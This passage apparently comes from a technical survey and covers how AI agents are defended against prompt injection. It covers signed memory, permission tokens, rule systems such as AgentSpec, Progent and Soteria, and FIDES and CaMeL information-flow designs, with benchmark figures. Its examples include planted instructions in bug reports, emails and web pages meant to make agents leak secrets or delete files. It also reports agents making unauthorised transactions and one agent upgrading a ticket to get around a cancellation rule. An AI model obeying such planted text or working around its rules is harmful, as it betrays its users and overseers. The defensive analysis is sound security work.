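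Leong also tested checks that don't depend on the model's judgment, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One program verified the cryptographic signature on each memory record before the model could see the record. A second program checked each deletion against a permission token that named one folder and that the model never saw.

The first program rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Some correctly signed records contained malicious requests, as might happen if a trusted component passed on an attacker's text. These led the models to attempt 83 deletions outside the permitted folder, and the second program blocked them all. In 34 of these attempts, the path was a shortcut inside the permitted folder that led outside it. An earlier version of the check, which looked only at the text of the path, would have allowed all 34.

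These programs follow fixed rules, so the results show that the rules worked on the cases Leong tried, but they don't rule out gaps that an attacker could find. The rules also did nothing about malicious requests within the permitted folder, and the agent deleted files in 31 of 42 such trials. The confused deputy problem remained inside that folder because the agent had permission to delete files there and the token couldn't show whether anyone wanted them deleted.

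The checks interfered little with legitimate work. The agents carried out 120 of 150 authorised deletions, and most of the failures came from a limit on the length of Claude's output. With a higher limit, they carried out 144.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

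| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A single Gray Swan attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 347 attempts. An agent that reads a public inbox could receive that many malicious messages without anyone noticing.

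By this formula, if 129 independent attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that bound assumes the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, so measured rates can differ greatly from the formula's. In tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, as VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card. If attempts were independent, the chance of a breach would pass 99% by the 24th. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others so hard that repeated attempts achieved little. When scenarios vary like this, using the average rate in the formula overstates the risk. Opus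 5's measured rate after 15 attempts, 2.0%, is also below the 3.0% in the table.

Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In one of Leong's searches against GPT-4.1-mini, the attacking LLM found a promising message within 62 queries, and that message then worked on all 120 new tasks. An attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on other copies, so many customers may be exposed at once.

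The success rate can also change without notice. Leong found two versions of GPT-4.1 behind the same model name. Under matching conditions, one carried out the malicious deletion in 1 of 126 trials and the other in 16 of 74. A developer can therefore use the formula to see how quickly small risks add up, but not to make a reliable forecast.

### Injections on the open web

How many attempts an agent will face depends on what attackers are doing. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, for known kinds of injection. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the visitor's machine, but Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to work. Most of the injections it found seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection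 Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

There were also attempts to manipulate search rankings and steal data. Detections of malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's summary, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

This suggests that an ordinary browsing agent in early 2026 rarely met a skilled attack. It is weaker evidence about an agent that somebody has a reason to target. A search for known patterns can miss new ones, and an archive of public pages doesn't include emails, support tickets or shared documents. Some attackers already have specific targets. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts containing hidden instructions meant to mislead the AI systems that Cloudflare uses to detect malicious code. The scripts were found on Cloudflare's platform in March.

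### Frequency and possibility

A more robust model takes harmful actions less often, but they remain possible. An agent whose email tool accepts any address can still write to a stranger. If an enforcement point allows only listed recipients, p is zero for everyone else, however many attempts are made. This holds only if the check is correct, and Leong's shortcut example shows how easily a check can have a gap. But a developer can find and fix such a gap, while nobody can yet list all the texts that would mislead a model.

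Resistance to injection also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% and the rate of data leaks was 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. A payment limit in code would have capped the cost of the unauthorised transactions, whatever caused them.

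Robustness matters most for the actions that a specification allows. No rule in Leong's experiment could separate wanted from unwanted deletions in the permitted folder, so only the model's judgment could prevent the unwanted ones. A developer who writes a good specification still has reason to choose the more robust model.

Leong's conclusion that consequential actions need external authorisation, whatever the measured attack success rate, is too strong as a general rule because some of these actions are easy to undo. If an agent occasionally adds a wrong label to a support ticket, a lower failure rate may be all the developer needs. But a developer whose agent can pay any account also has to consider how much money a single payment could lose, which a more robust model doesn't reduce.

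## How is a specification written and enforced?

To stop the calendar agent from telling colleagues about a medical appointment, someone has to turn a general privacy concern into code that can block a particular email. Doshi and colleagues work through most of the steps on paper. Their example has no attacker, but the steps would be the same with one.

### From a worry to two rules

Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. It looks for harm that arises from the way parts of a system interact, even when each part works properly. This suits the calendar agent, because listing events, moving a meeting and sending an email are all harmless on their own. The analysis has four steps:

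1. List everyone the agent affects. The user deals with it directly, and the other people at a meeting feel the effects.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Attendees value prompt news of changes, so late notice is a loss.
3. Find the behaviours that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
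4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements that prevent them.

Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees. Notification emails may contain only essential event details and must leave out private information, such as the user's reasons for a change, unless the user authorises sharing it.

Because the requirements leave "private" and "promptly" undefined, Doshi and colleagues refine them into two specifications:

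- **Privacy rule (information flow):** As before, no email may contain details of an event that its recipient isn't attending. Anything derived from those details is at least as private.
- **Notification rule (order of calls):** Directly after each `update_event` call, the agent must make one `send_email` call to every attendee.

Refining the requirements into rules changes their meaning. The original privacy requirement counts an event's title as an essential detail, but in the example the title names the treatment. The privacy rule depends only on who is attending, not on which details are sensitive. This blocks the leak, but it would also stop the agent from explaining that a meeting clashes with a public lecture, unless the user has marked the lecture as shareable. A smaller difference is that the notification requirement covers the *other* attendees while the rule covers *every* attendee,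 so a program that implemented the rule literally would make the agent email its own user too.

### Four tiers

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting limits into four tiers, according to what the enforcement point should do:

| Tier | What the enforcement point does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private details going into an email |
| Require | Insists on a further call | One email to each attendee after a change |
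| Allow | Runs the call without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The "require" tier is harder to enforce than the others because code outside the model can refuse a call but can't make the model request one. The code can only block other calls until the model takes the required action, such as sending an email, or report at the end that the model never took it.

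Limits in different tiers can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. The agent presumably has to list events to find a clash, so under this policy it could never send the notifications it is supposed to send. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would satisfy both rules. They also suggest asking for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. That would mean fewer questions, but it would miss the leak in their own example, which went to coworkers.

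### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to search a description of the agent's steps, tools and messages, and found no leaks once the policy was in place. Each message had labels for confidentiality and integrity, and a leak was defined as private data reaching a tool that shouldn't receive it.

The search also found safe sequences in which the agent creates an event, moves it and emails the participants. This result matters because a policy that blocked every call would also have no leaks.

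The check's result applies only to the Alloy description, and only to sequences no longer than those it searched. It assumes that all data carries the right labels and that every call passes through the enforcement point. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built that enforcement point, so the result doesn't show that a running agent would obey the policy. The check also can't establish whether the two rules are the ones that the user and the attendees needed.

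### Rules about one call

The simplest kind of rule checks the arguments of a single tool call. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coding agent that can push files to GitHub. The rule raises an error if any file being pushed contains text in the format of a secret key. This check needs no record of the agent's earlier actions, but it misses secrets in any other format.

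*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches rules to events. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The payment to the son goes through, while a payment to a new employee called Bob waits for the user's answer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the LLM to reconsider. This last response is not a firm limit, because it returns the decision to the model.

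Such checks are fast. Loading and testing an AgentSpec rule took a few milliseconds, while a coding agent's whole run took 25 seconds on average. In a test with a robot agent, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, prevented 96 risky scenarios by itself.

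### Permissions for one task

A fixed rule about email can't suit both a user who wants to send one and a user who only wants a summary of the inbox. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have an LLM write a new set of permissions for each task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The LLM reads the user's request and allows only a search for that email.
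2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the LLM proposes permission to read mail, look up Slack details and post messages.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the LLM narrows the posting permission to messages where `to=alice`.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, and Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.

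Letting the LLM update the permissions after it reads text from untrusted sources is risky, so Progent uses a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, to compare each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other update needs approval, as 6% of updates did in the tests.

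Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of banking, travel, Slack and office agents. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, Progent approved every expansion of the permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote the permissions and does not depend on the guarantee. When GPT-4o wrote the permissions from the user's request alone and never updated them, the rate was 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

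Such permissions can't stop an attack that stays within them, such as a planted review that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that Progent doesn't address attacks on the text an agent produces, because it checks only tool calls.

### Logic over a sequence of calls

Some limits depend on what happened earlier. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use two kinds of specification. A tool contract covers one call. For a payment tool, the contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method beforehand, and a confirmation number afterwards. A policy specification covers the whole record of calls. The rule that an airline agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it is, in slightly simplified notation:

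∀c₁: Cancel(x). ∃c₂: LookUp(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

In the formula, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ≺ means "happened before" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that for every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that looked up the same reservation.

Before each tool call, Soteria's monitor adds the proposed call to the record and tests the formulas on the updated record. If the agent tries to cancel reservation RES123 without having looked it up, the formula is false. The monitor blocks the call and gives the model the reason, so it can do the lookup and try again. Looking up a different reservation doesn't help, because x and x′ must match. But the formula doesn't ensure that the model uses what the lookup returned, so the full cancellation rule in He et al. also requires an earlier check showing that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights.

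Soteria also has the model write a plan before it acts, and a verification program checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. This helps with the "require" tier. For example, one rule requires an agent to read each file back after writing it. A monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the read will follow, but the plan shows whether one is scheduled.

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work, such as editing documents. With Soteria, the agents broke no rules. With the alternatives, which included AgentSpec, they avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks in any test. Agents using Soteria also completed more of the customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks without breaking a rule, against 56% with the best alternative. In retail, without Soteria, it had often collected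 all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. Soteria's plan specified when to act.

The zero shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the airline's policy, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforced. Soteria's advantage in completed tasks varies. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% with no guardrail, but it broke rules in most of the tasks it completed without one. Soteria also more than doubled the cost of an Opus airline task, from $0.32 to $0.80. The tasks were ordinary requests, so none of these figures measures resistance to attack.

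### Where the check has to be

A rule has no effect on a call that bypasses the enforcement point. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools, which requires no changes to the agent. But calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy. To cover those, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's code.

When a tool runs programs, an enforcement point may check every command without detecting what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *ActPlane* (2026) instead enforces its rules in the operating system, where a script's effects on files are visible regardless of which command started it.

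The check also has to be outside the model, where an attacker's text can't influence it. A second model doesn't provide the same protection. He and colleagues tested several alternatives, including NeMo Guardrails, which uses an LLM to judge each call against the written policy. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the agent committed 11 violations both with and without the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini, the judge reduced violations from 29 to 23.

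Code that enforces a specification from outside the agent's model can still rely on a model to classify content. Balunović and colleagues let rules call classifiers that detect personal information or unsafe code. A rule against emailing personal information then applies only when the classifier recognises that information in the email. Label-based checks, which track where data came from, avoid this particular weakness.

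### Human approval

The "confirm" tier works only if people read the prompts. In the Anthropic study where people refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands, the refusal rate fell as they saw more prompts. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers were paid and had none of their own projects at stake, so developers may take more care with real systems. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt.

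*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A long run of approvals is not reliable evidence of a user's settled preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A rule stops every call it covers, but a refusal stops only one, and the agent may then try another route. This happened to one person in the study, who had refused several requests.

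Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. This supports Doshi and colleagues' approach of asking for confirmation only when the answer could lead to a real loss and leaving everything else to the other tiers.

### The cost of writing rules

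Writing the formal rules can take little work, at least for an agent with a narrow job. He et al. needed a few hours for each of their three sets, which contain 24, 33 and 41 formulas. *ActPlane* reports that an LLM translated 607 written policies, most of them structurally simple, for about three cents each, compared with an estimated $11 each for a software engineer.

Those figures, however, cover only the translation of policies that somebody had already written. The LLM's low price doesn't include the work that Doshi and colleagues start with, which is finding out what people could lose and deciding which losses to prevent.

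A model that drafts rules also makes mistakes that are easy to miss. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of risky code, but some protected only the files that o1 had seen in examples. A rule for a robot was too broad and banned all pouring, even for watering plants. In *AIR* (2026), some of GPT-5's rules were similarly too specific and others too abstract.

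Rules that are too loose are worse, because they run without an error message. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a policy for "the assigned nurse" that becomes a rule for any nurse. When an LLM drafted the rules directly, 60% of policies that depended on ownership lost that condition, as did 44% of those that depended on a record's status.

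Another model can check the draft. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translates rules back into ordinary language so that an LLM can compare them with the original sentences. The comparison found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted. It also missed five real errors, three of which were rules that had lost a condition, a fault that makes rules too loose. In *ActGov* (2026), an LLM only proposes rules, a formal check tests them against properties that must always hold, and an administrator approves them before use.

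Neither method can guarantee a faithful translation, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines as a rule that gives the same decision as the original text in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can test this directly, because the original text is ambiguous. But a person can review a draft rule once, before any attacker is involved, and that review covers every later call.

### Wrong rules, perfectly enforced

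People get rules wrong as well. Balunović and colleagues describe a rule that forbids an agent to send email after reading a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. The printed code reverses the last condition, so it would block email to the owner and allow it to everyone else. The code is an illustration rather than deployed software, but specialists made this mistake in a rule only a few lines long.

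When He and colleagues audited their results, they found and corrected wrongly encoded and missing rules in their own sets. A set can also leave a loophole even when each rule is correct. In one airline task, an agent with no guardrail upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But an agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that nobody had flown and then cancel it without breaking either of their two cancellation rules.

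*ToolGuardian* (2026) sums up the objection as "determinism is not the same as correctness". It proposes testing rules like other software, for example by using scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author, and by deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests detect the change. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so a test that exposes the fault will keep exposing it until someone fixes it. The system's default also affects how soon people notice a missing rule. Systems like Progent block any call that no rule allows, so a forgotten permission usually causes a refused task and a complaint. If a system instead allows everything its rules don't forbid, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until an agent does damage.

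### General-purpose agents

Most of the successful examples involve a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow job because they think it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. An airline can list the conditions for a cancellation, but the maker of a general assistant doesn't know in advance whether a user will want to delete a folder or protect it.

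The main approach is to write rules for each task. *Sapien* (2026) has an LLM turn each user's request into rules about sequences of tool calls. It then assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and checks whether the rules permit any sequence that would carry out the attack. The test is demanding because the agent's own good judgment can't improve the score. *Sapien* concludes that current LLMs can write such rules well enough to give strong protection across varied tasks, without people writing or auditing them.

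The method needs a request specific enough to set permissions from. "Email Alice the quarterly report" names a recipient and a file. "Do what's on Alice's list" doesn't identify the actions, so the agent needs more permissions after it reads the list, and someone has to decide whether to approve them. If nobody reviews these additions, the text of the list partly determines what the agent may do.

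Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules that apply to every task. A permission written for one task can't allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. For example, a company can forbid an assistant from ever changing payroll bank details, even though it can't predict everything its staff will ask for.

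## What must be specified when an agent reads outside content?

A rule about a single tool call can check that a payment goes to a known account, but not whether a web page prompted the payment. To check that, the enforcement point needs a record of what the agent read before it requested the payment. Web pages, emails, bug reports, shared documents and notes saved from earlier sessions can all contain text that an outsider wrote.

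### Why recognising bad text isn't enough

A filter that removes malicious text before the model reads it may also remove harmless instructions, which are common in outside content and which agents often need. A checkout page may ask customers to log in first, for example. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that each require the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction. With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of them. It completed none with a filter called ProtectAI and 10% with another, PIGuard. A third filter, PromptGuard2, didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% without it.

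A better filter would make fewer mistakes, but an instruction's wording alone isn't enough to determine whether it is malicious. Li and colleagues point out that the same instruction can be legitimate in a website's own menus and malicious in a customer review.

An agent can't ignore outside content completely either, because it may contain details the agent needs, such as the identifier of the report for Alice. A specification can instead allow content to supply such details but not to add an operation, a recipient or a permission, which is the limit given in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*. Applying this limit doesn't require a definition of malicious text.

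### Integrity and confidentiality labels

Information-flow control is a long-established way to enforce such limits. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which specifies who may receive it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which presents the original design of FIDES, the labelling system in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

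When an agent derives new data z from x and y, the result takes the most restrictive combination of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ(x) is the label of x, and ⊔ is the join of two labels. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. If the confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers, the join is the set of readers on both lists.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that, like the calendar agent's leak, involves no attack. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both messages, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could reply automatically.

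FIDES restricts the agent's reply even if it contains no sales figures, because software can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read.

Before each tool call, code outside the model checks the labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
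- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data to recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(data), meaning that every recipient is already allowed to read it.

Under the permitted-flow policy, a prompt injection could still trigger an email, but only to people entitled to its contents. The trusted-action policy would block that email, but it would let Alex send the figures to someone new, because his own request is trusted.

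The developer has to supply the starting labels. For common kinds of outside content, reasonable labels are:

| Content | Integrity | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Email | Untrusted, except details that the mail system has authenticated | Sender and recipients |
| Issue on a public software project | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Shared document | Untrusted if an outsider can edit it | People with access to the document |
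| Saved memory | Combined label of everything that influenced the entry | Same |

The developer must also state which tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, which of their arguments must be trusted, and what happens when a check fails.

### Microsoft's issue-sorting agent, call by call

Microsoft's documentation applies these labels to the issue-sorting agent. Its version has three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity), and the highest level wins when data is combined. In the example, a stranger files what looks like an ordinary bug report, with a planted instruction to read the project's secrets file and post the contents as a comment. Suppose the model is completely fooled:

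| Step | Label on the result | Label on the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to sort issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | No check needed |
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| `read_file` on the secrets file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| `post_comment` with the secrets | No result | Untrusted, private | Refused, because the tool accepts only public data |
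| `write_file`, if the agent tries that next | No result | Untrusted, private | Refused, because the tool doesn't accept untrusted influence |

Microsoft's sample settings turn both refusals into requests for human approval. A developer can choose to block the calls outright.

The sample stops the theft, but `post_comment` limits only confidentiality and has no integrity rule. Immediately after `read_issue`, the context is untrusted but still public, so the comment tool would run. An attacker could get the agent to post false or abusive comments in the project's name. Microsoft's launch post describes the agent as unable to comment while any untrusted content is in scope, but the settings in the post don't enforce that. Adding an integrity rule would stop the agent from commenting on any issue it had read, and those comments are part of its job. A developer could instead have a person approve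 each comment, or let the agent choose from a few fixed replies.

The sample also blocks some legitimate work. The agent has `read_file` partly to quote source code, but the tool labels every file private, so a public comment that quotes one needs approval. Labeling published code public and the secrets file private would be better. In a private project, the issue itself is private, so the agent needs approval for any comment on it, even though everyone who could read the comment can already read the issue. A list of permitted readers would avoid this, since the check would show that the comment reaches nobody new.

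### What happens to unlabelled data

Developers will forget to label some tools. According to Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled tool output defaults to untrusted and public, so a forgotten tool "fails closed". This default protects integrity but not confidentiality, because private data from an unlabelled tool would be treated as public.

Suppose a developer connects the issue-sorting agent to an internal customer database that contains no text from outsiders, and forgets to label it. If the agent has read nothing else, the default reverses both decisions:

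| Customer database | Label | `write_file` | `post_comment` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | Trusted, private | Allowed | Refused |
| Not labelled | Untrusted, public | Refused | Allowed |

The agent can't use a customer record to edit a file, but it can publish the record. As with other forgotten rules, someone will probably complain about the refused edit but not about the disclosure. A dry run wouldn't reveal the disclosure either, because it reports only what the framework would have blocked.

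The integrity default is uncertain. The launch post in May 2026 said that unlabelled tools count as trusted, and another passage of the current documentation says that their output inherits the label of their inputs, so developers should test the version they use. None of these rules makes an unlabelled database private.

The simplest remedy is to change the default confidentiality to private. This would cause some unnecessary refusals when a public source has no label. Microsoft also suggests inferring labels, by treating a tool's output as private if the tool requires a login and as untrusted if it reaches outside systems.

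### Hiding text from the model that acts

In the walkthrough, the model reads the attacker's text, and the checks limit what it can do afterwards. A stricter design keeps the text away from that model. Willison proposed the basic version in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, which adds a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

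1. The main model calls the email tool. The software stores the messages in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, which the software labels untrusted.
3. The main model sends the second variable to the colleague named in the user's request.

The main model never reads the emails, so its context stays trusted and it can still use its tools. As with the assistant that emails the day's schedule, an instruction planted in an email can change only what the outgoing message says. A stricter policy could prevent that too by requiring the message's contents to be trusted.

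Some tasks depend on the content of the text. If the user wants a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, the main model needs a yes-or-no answer about the email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to those two answers and record the restriction in the label. A policy may then let the answer trigger an action, because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence. That is reasonable for a meeting, but if the question is whether an invoice looks genuine, one bit is enough to get a fake invoice accepted. The specification therefore has to define which answers may trigger which actions.

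Microsoft's framework hides untrusted text from the main model by default, although its walkthrough turns this off to demonstrate the checks. Hiding text requires an extra model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak through an agent's behaviour. If an agent orders a medical test only when a private email mentions an illness, anyone who sees the order can infer the illness, even if the order contains no private text. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every outward action once the agent has read private data.

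### CaMeL: planning before reading

In CaMeL (introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the main model writes its whole plan before it sees any outside content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main model turns the user's request into a Python program, and that a quarantined model handles any untrusted text the program needs to process. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks security policies at each tool call.

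Outside content can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. If the program pays an invoice when it is overdue, a false date can trigger the payment, but planted text can't make the agent delete files. A separate policy has to stop the program from taking the payee's account number from the invoice.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its main model chooses each step after the previous one. The model can also look inside a variable, which makes its context untrusted and restricts its later actions. CaMeL's planner can't do this, so it can't plan a request like "Do what's on Alice's list".

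The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output, since it writes code to process results it hasn't seen. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python has features that make a plan difficult to analyse before it runs. Both designs assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which may not be true of third-party tools.

### Results on AgentDojo and since

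Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025. Without defences, GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. With policy checks, it carried out none, although the checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed:

| Agent using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Checks, with outside text in the context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
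| FIDES, with checks and hidden text | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The count of zero successful attacks depends on fields being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a developer has no list of attacks to work from. The researchers also excluded a few apparent successes after inspecting them. Some of these attacks had changed the text of an answer, which the policies aren't designed to prevent, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

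The table also makes the undefended agent look better than it would in a deployment where people have to approve its consequential actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the tasks that agents could finish without approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent could finish 24% of tasks this way, and FIDES could finish 50%.

CaMeL also reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to nearly zero while completing many of the tasks. But Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, whereas all the tasks in AgentDyn do. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models they report in detail.

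Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed plans. The set-up may also have contributed, because CaMeL needs a lot of preparation. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add output formats to every tool description to get reasonable results, and *AutoDojo* (2026) excluded CaMeL from its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. Either way, CaMeL's AgentDojo results overstated its usefulness for open-ended work.

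Stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks on undefended systems succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%.

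So CaMeL adds little protection for the strongest models on this benchmark. Its remaining value is against attacks the benchmark doesn't contain, and a developer has to weigh that against completing noticeably fewer tasks.

A system built on the same principles as FIDES won't necessarily match its results. *A2M* (2026) found that, with GLM-4.6, a "FIDES-style" defence still let 11% to 23% of attacks succeed in three of the paper's categories.

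### One untrusted item restricts the rest of the run

The main drawback of labelling is that untrusted text restricts every later step. Once an agent has read a stranger's email, its whole context is untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks even actions unrelated to the email. This explains most of the fall in success on the Slack tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0%, when Costa and colleagues added checks without hiding any text.

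*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions planted in outside content did more harm when undefended agents read them early. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent read them in the first step, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. The tasks in these groups may have differed in other ways, but an instruction that arrives early has more chances to influence the agent.

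Hiding text in variables avoids some unnecessary restrictions if the model opens the variables only with good reason. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia, which has access to the labels and policies and must justify opening a variable. With o3-mini, it finished 59% of tasks without approval, compared with 50% for FIDES.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of content, which changes its label to trusted. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Each decision then matters more, because endorsing the email also approves any planted line the user missed. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop every malicious action, which is optimistic given how rarely people refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

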